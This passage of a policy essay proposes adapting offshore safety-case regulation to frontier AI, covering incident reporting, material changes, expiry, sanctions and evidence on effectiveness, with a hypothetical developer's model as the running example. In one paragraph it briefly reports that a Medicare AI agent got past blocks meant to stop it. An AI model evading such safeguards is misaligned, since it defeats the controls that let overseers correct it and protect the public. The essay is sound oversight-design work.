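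A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of recording it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the breach. The first 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to look at how quickly the developer notices its models' misbehaviour. A safety case could commit the developer to a detection time, and inspectors could plant incidents to test whether the developer meets it.

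The government was responsible for the last nine days of delay before the prime minister's office heard. OpenAI had sent its message to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff took almost 36 hours to notice it. A reporting law should therefore name one address that someone watches around the clock.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", but most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. An equivalent breach of a Californian portal would probably not have counted. Minor breaches are worth reporting because they can expose the same weaknesses as serious ones. The Medicare agent did little damage, but it got past blocks meant to stop it.

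Developers also need a reason to report. Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 10% chance of being caught. If reporting the incident would lead to a 5 million penalty, hiding it is cheaper unless the penalty for concealment exceeds 50 million. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time. That should help, though the protection should not cover a developer that reports the same failure every month and never fixes it.

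### When a change is material

An accepted safety case gradually stops matching the system it describes. British regulations bar an operator from making a "material change" until HSE has accepted a revised case. Under HSE's guidance, quoted by the industry's trade body, OEUK, in *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, a change is likely to be material if it alters the basis on which HSE accepted the original case. Operators find this hard to apply, so OEUK grades typical changes on a scale from "yes" through "possible" to "no".

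Australia's rules are more specific. An operator must submit a revised case if it plans modifications that the current one doesn't cover, significantly changes its safety management, or loses a control that the case identifies as critical to safety. It must also do so if the technical knowledge behind the case becomes outdated, even if nothing on the platform has changed. These tests might apply to Larkspur 2 as follows.

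| Change | Material? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Faster servers running the same model | No | Nothing in the argument depends on speed |
| Further training | Yes | Orrin tested a different model |
| A web browser or the ability to run code | Yes | The case covers text access only |
| Ten times as many customers | Likely | More people may attempt misuse, and the monitoring staff may not keep up |
| A new version of the monitoring software | Possible | It may miss attacks that the old one caught |
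| Half as many people monitoring alerts | Yes | The case relies on them |
| Researchers discover that the main test misses dangerous abilities | Yes | The evidence is outdated, although Orrin has changed nothing |

Wider use is the easiest change to overlook because the model stays the same. Suppose the regulator tolerates a yearly catastrophe risk of one in 10 million, and a safety case for one million users puts the risk at one in 20 million. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of users, it reaches the limit at two million users and is five times the limit at 10 million. The safety case should therefore state a maximum number of users, or at least the number at which Orrin must repeat its analysis.

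Small updates can add up in the same way. If each one raises the risk by 5%, fifteen of them more than double it, although none would look material by itself. Australian operators have to revise their case when a series of modifications would together change the risk significantly. NOPSEMA suggests they keep a register of changes so they notice when this happens.

Replacements that look identical also need care. NOPSEMA describes a crane whose hoist motor failed while lowering 50 tonnes of equipment, killing a crew member. A week earlier, someone had replaced the motor with one that looked very similar and fitted the same position but had different torque. Orrin could make the same mistake by installing a newer monitoring model that scores better on average but misses one kind of attack.

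The developer usually decides first whether a change is material, and has a reason to decide that it isn't. NOPSEMA limits this discretion by expecting operators to define in the safety case which changes they may make on their own. Orrin's case could allow updates that don't change the model's tools and that keep its scores on ten named tests below fixed limits. The regulator would check a sample of these updates, as nuclear inspectors do with minor modifications.

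Rules like this would also save time. NOPSEMA normally has 30 days to decide on a revised case and 90 on a new one, and a developer that updates its model every month can't wait 30 days each time. The FDA already lets makers of AI-based medical devices get certain planned changes approved in advance. Advance approval works less well for frontier models, because further training can give them abilities that nobody planned.

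### Revision every five years, or expiry

Australian operators must submit a revised safety case every five years, even if nothing seems to have changed. They must show what the past five years have taught them about their earlier assumptions and explain how they will keep their controls working. A regulation that took effect in June 2025 clarified that revisions made in between do not restart the five-year period, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024). An operator therefore can't avoid a full review by submitting a series of partial revisions.

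Five years is too long for AI. ChatGPT did not exist five years before debate about Larkspur-style cases began in 2026. DeepMind expected its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for successors released within four months, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch lasts one year.

A duty to revise is also weaker than an expiry date. An Australian safety case stays in force when the five years are up, and NOPSEMA has to take action against an operator that fails to submit a new one. If NOPSEMA rejects a revised case, the old case remains in force, although NOPSEMA must then consider withdrawing its acceptance of the old one. That could be dangerous if the old case needed revising because it had proved wrong. With an expiry date, permission ends unless the developer acts to renew it. The regulator doesn't have to take action against the developer, and the developer has a reason to submit its new case early.

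### Why withdrawal is rare

NOPSEMA can withdraw its acceptance if an operator breaks the safety law, ignores an inspector's notice, fails to revise its case when required, or submits a revision that NOPSEMA rejects. It must first give at least 30 days' notice and consider the operator's reply. After a withdrawal, the operator has to make the platform safe and stop work. NOPSEMA describes withdrawal as a sanction for extreme circumstances, when other forms of enforcement have failed.

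That reluctance is understandable. Stopping a platform usually costs the operator far more than a fair penalty for the breach would, and workers who did nothing wrong may lose their jobs. An AI regulator would face the same problem on a larger scale, because hospitals and banks may have built a model into their daily work. Withdrawing permission can also lead people to ask why the regulator accepted the case. Officials may therefore keep giving the developer another chance.

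Smaller sanctions can give a regulator choices between a warning and a shutdown. Australia's new regulations gave NOPSEMA more of these choices by adding infringement notices, civil penalties, injunctions and undertakings that courts can enforce. An AI regulator could stop Orrin from taking new customers, switch off one of the model's tools or limit how many requests each customer can make. Narrower restrictions in June 2026 might have let Anthropic's American customers keep using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

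Suspending a model would cost less if customers had an older version to fall back on. Suppose a flaw in Larkspur 2 has a 1% chance each week of causing 5 billion of harm, an expected 50 million a week. Cutting customers off completely would cost them 100 million a week, but moving them to Larkspur 1 would cost only 10 million. A regulator that compares costs would suspend the flawed model if customers could move to Larkspur 1, but would otherwise leave it running. The safety case should name an accepted older version to which customers can return, and Orrin should rehearse the switch before anyone needs it.

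Thirty days' notice is too long when a model is helping attackers. Australian inspectors can separately prohibit work that poses an immediate threat. An AI regulator would need a similar power, such as suspending a model for seven days and hearing the developer's objections during that time. The regulator and the developer could also agree in advance on what triggers a suspension. If Orrin's case requires access to stop once the monitoring system has been down for an hour, nobody has to decide under pressure whether an hour is long enough.

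None of this works for a model that anyone can download, because neither the developer nor the regulator can take back the copies. A regulator should therefore demand much stronger evidence before it accepts a case for such a release.

### Do safety-case regimes reduce accidents?

The most direct evidence comes from HSE's 1995 evaluation of its own offshore regulations. HSE examined 13 safety cases that estimated the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Added together, the estimates fell from 4 deaths a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. But three old platforms accounted for 82% of that reduction, and the estimated risk on the other ten fell by only about half. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce, and HSE had not formally tested whether they were typical.

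These figures are predictions by the operators and their contractors, in documents written to persuade HSE. Some of the improvements were only planned. HSE also warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since the three old platforms were undergoing major modifications partly for commercial reasons.

Changes that followed specific objections are better evidence that review had an effect. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection to an escape route. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. Without the review, these changes would probably have come later or not at all, though nobody can say how many deaths they prevented.

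Researchers from Aberdeen University, working for HSE, also surveyed managers and workers. Nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the rest credited Lord Cullen's report. Of the 1,102 workers who replied, 72% felt more confident because every installation would need an accepted case, but more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases. Workers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of the regime's success, especially among those who misunderstood who was responsible for their safety.

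The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE expected most of the financial benefits to come later, from fewer ordinary accidents.

Later inspections found poor maintenance that accepting safety cases had not prevented. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 offshore installations, about 40% of the total, in a programme called Key Programme 3. Every operator needed an accepted safety case, but the maintenance of safety-critical equipment varied widely and was poor on many of the installations. Safety cases may still have helped, since maintenance might have been worse without them.

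A better study would be hard to design. The regulations applied to the whole industry at once, so there was no comparable group of British platforms without them. Many companies had already started making improvements after Piper Alpha, some because they expected the regulations, so comparing the years before and after 1992 would not isolate the regulations' effect either.

Disasters are also too rare to settle the question. Suppose one on the scale of Piper Alpha would happen every 20 years on average without safety cases and every 60 years with them. The chance of going 30 years with no such disaster would then be about 22% without safety cases and 61% with them. Britain has gone more than 30 years without one, but on these assumptions that is only modest evidence that safety cases work, even before allowing for better technology and what companies learned from Piper Alpha.

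An AI regulator could learn more from frequent events than from disasters. It could send each developer planted requests in randomly chosen weeks, and compare how quickly staff respond just after an inspection with how quickly they respond several months later. A few developers would be enough, because each would provide dozens of measurements a year. If response times grew steadily longer after each inspection, the regulator would know it needed to inspect more often.
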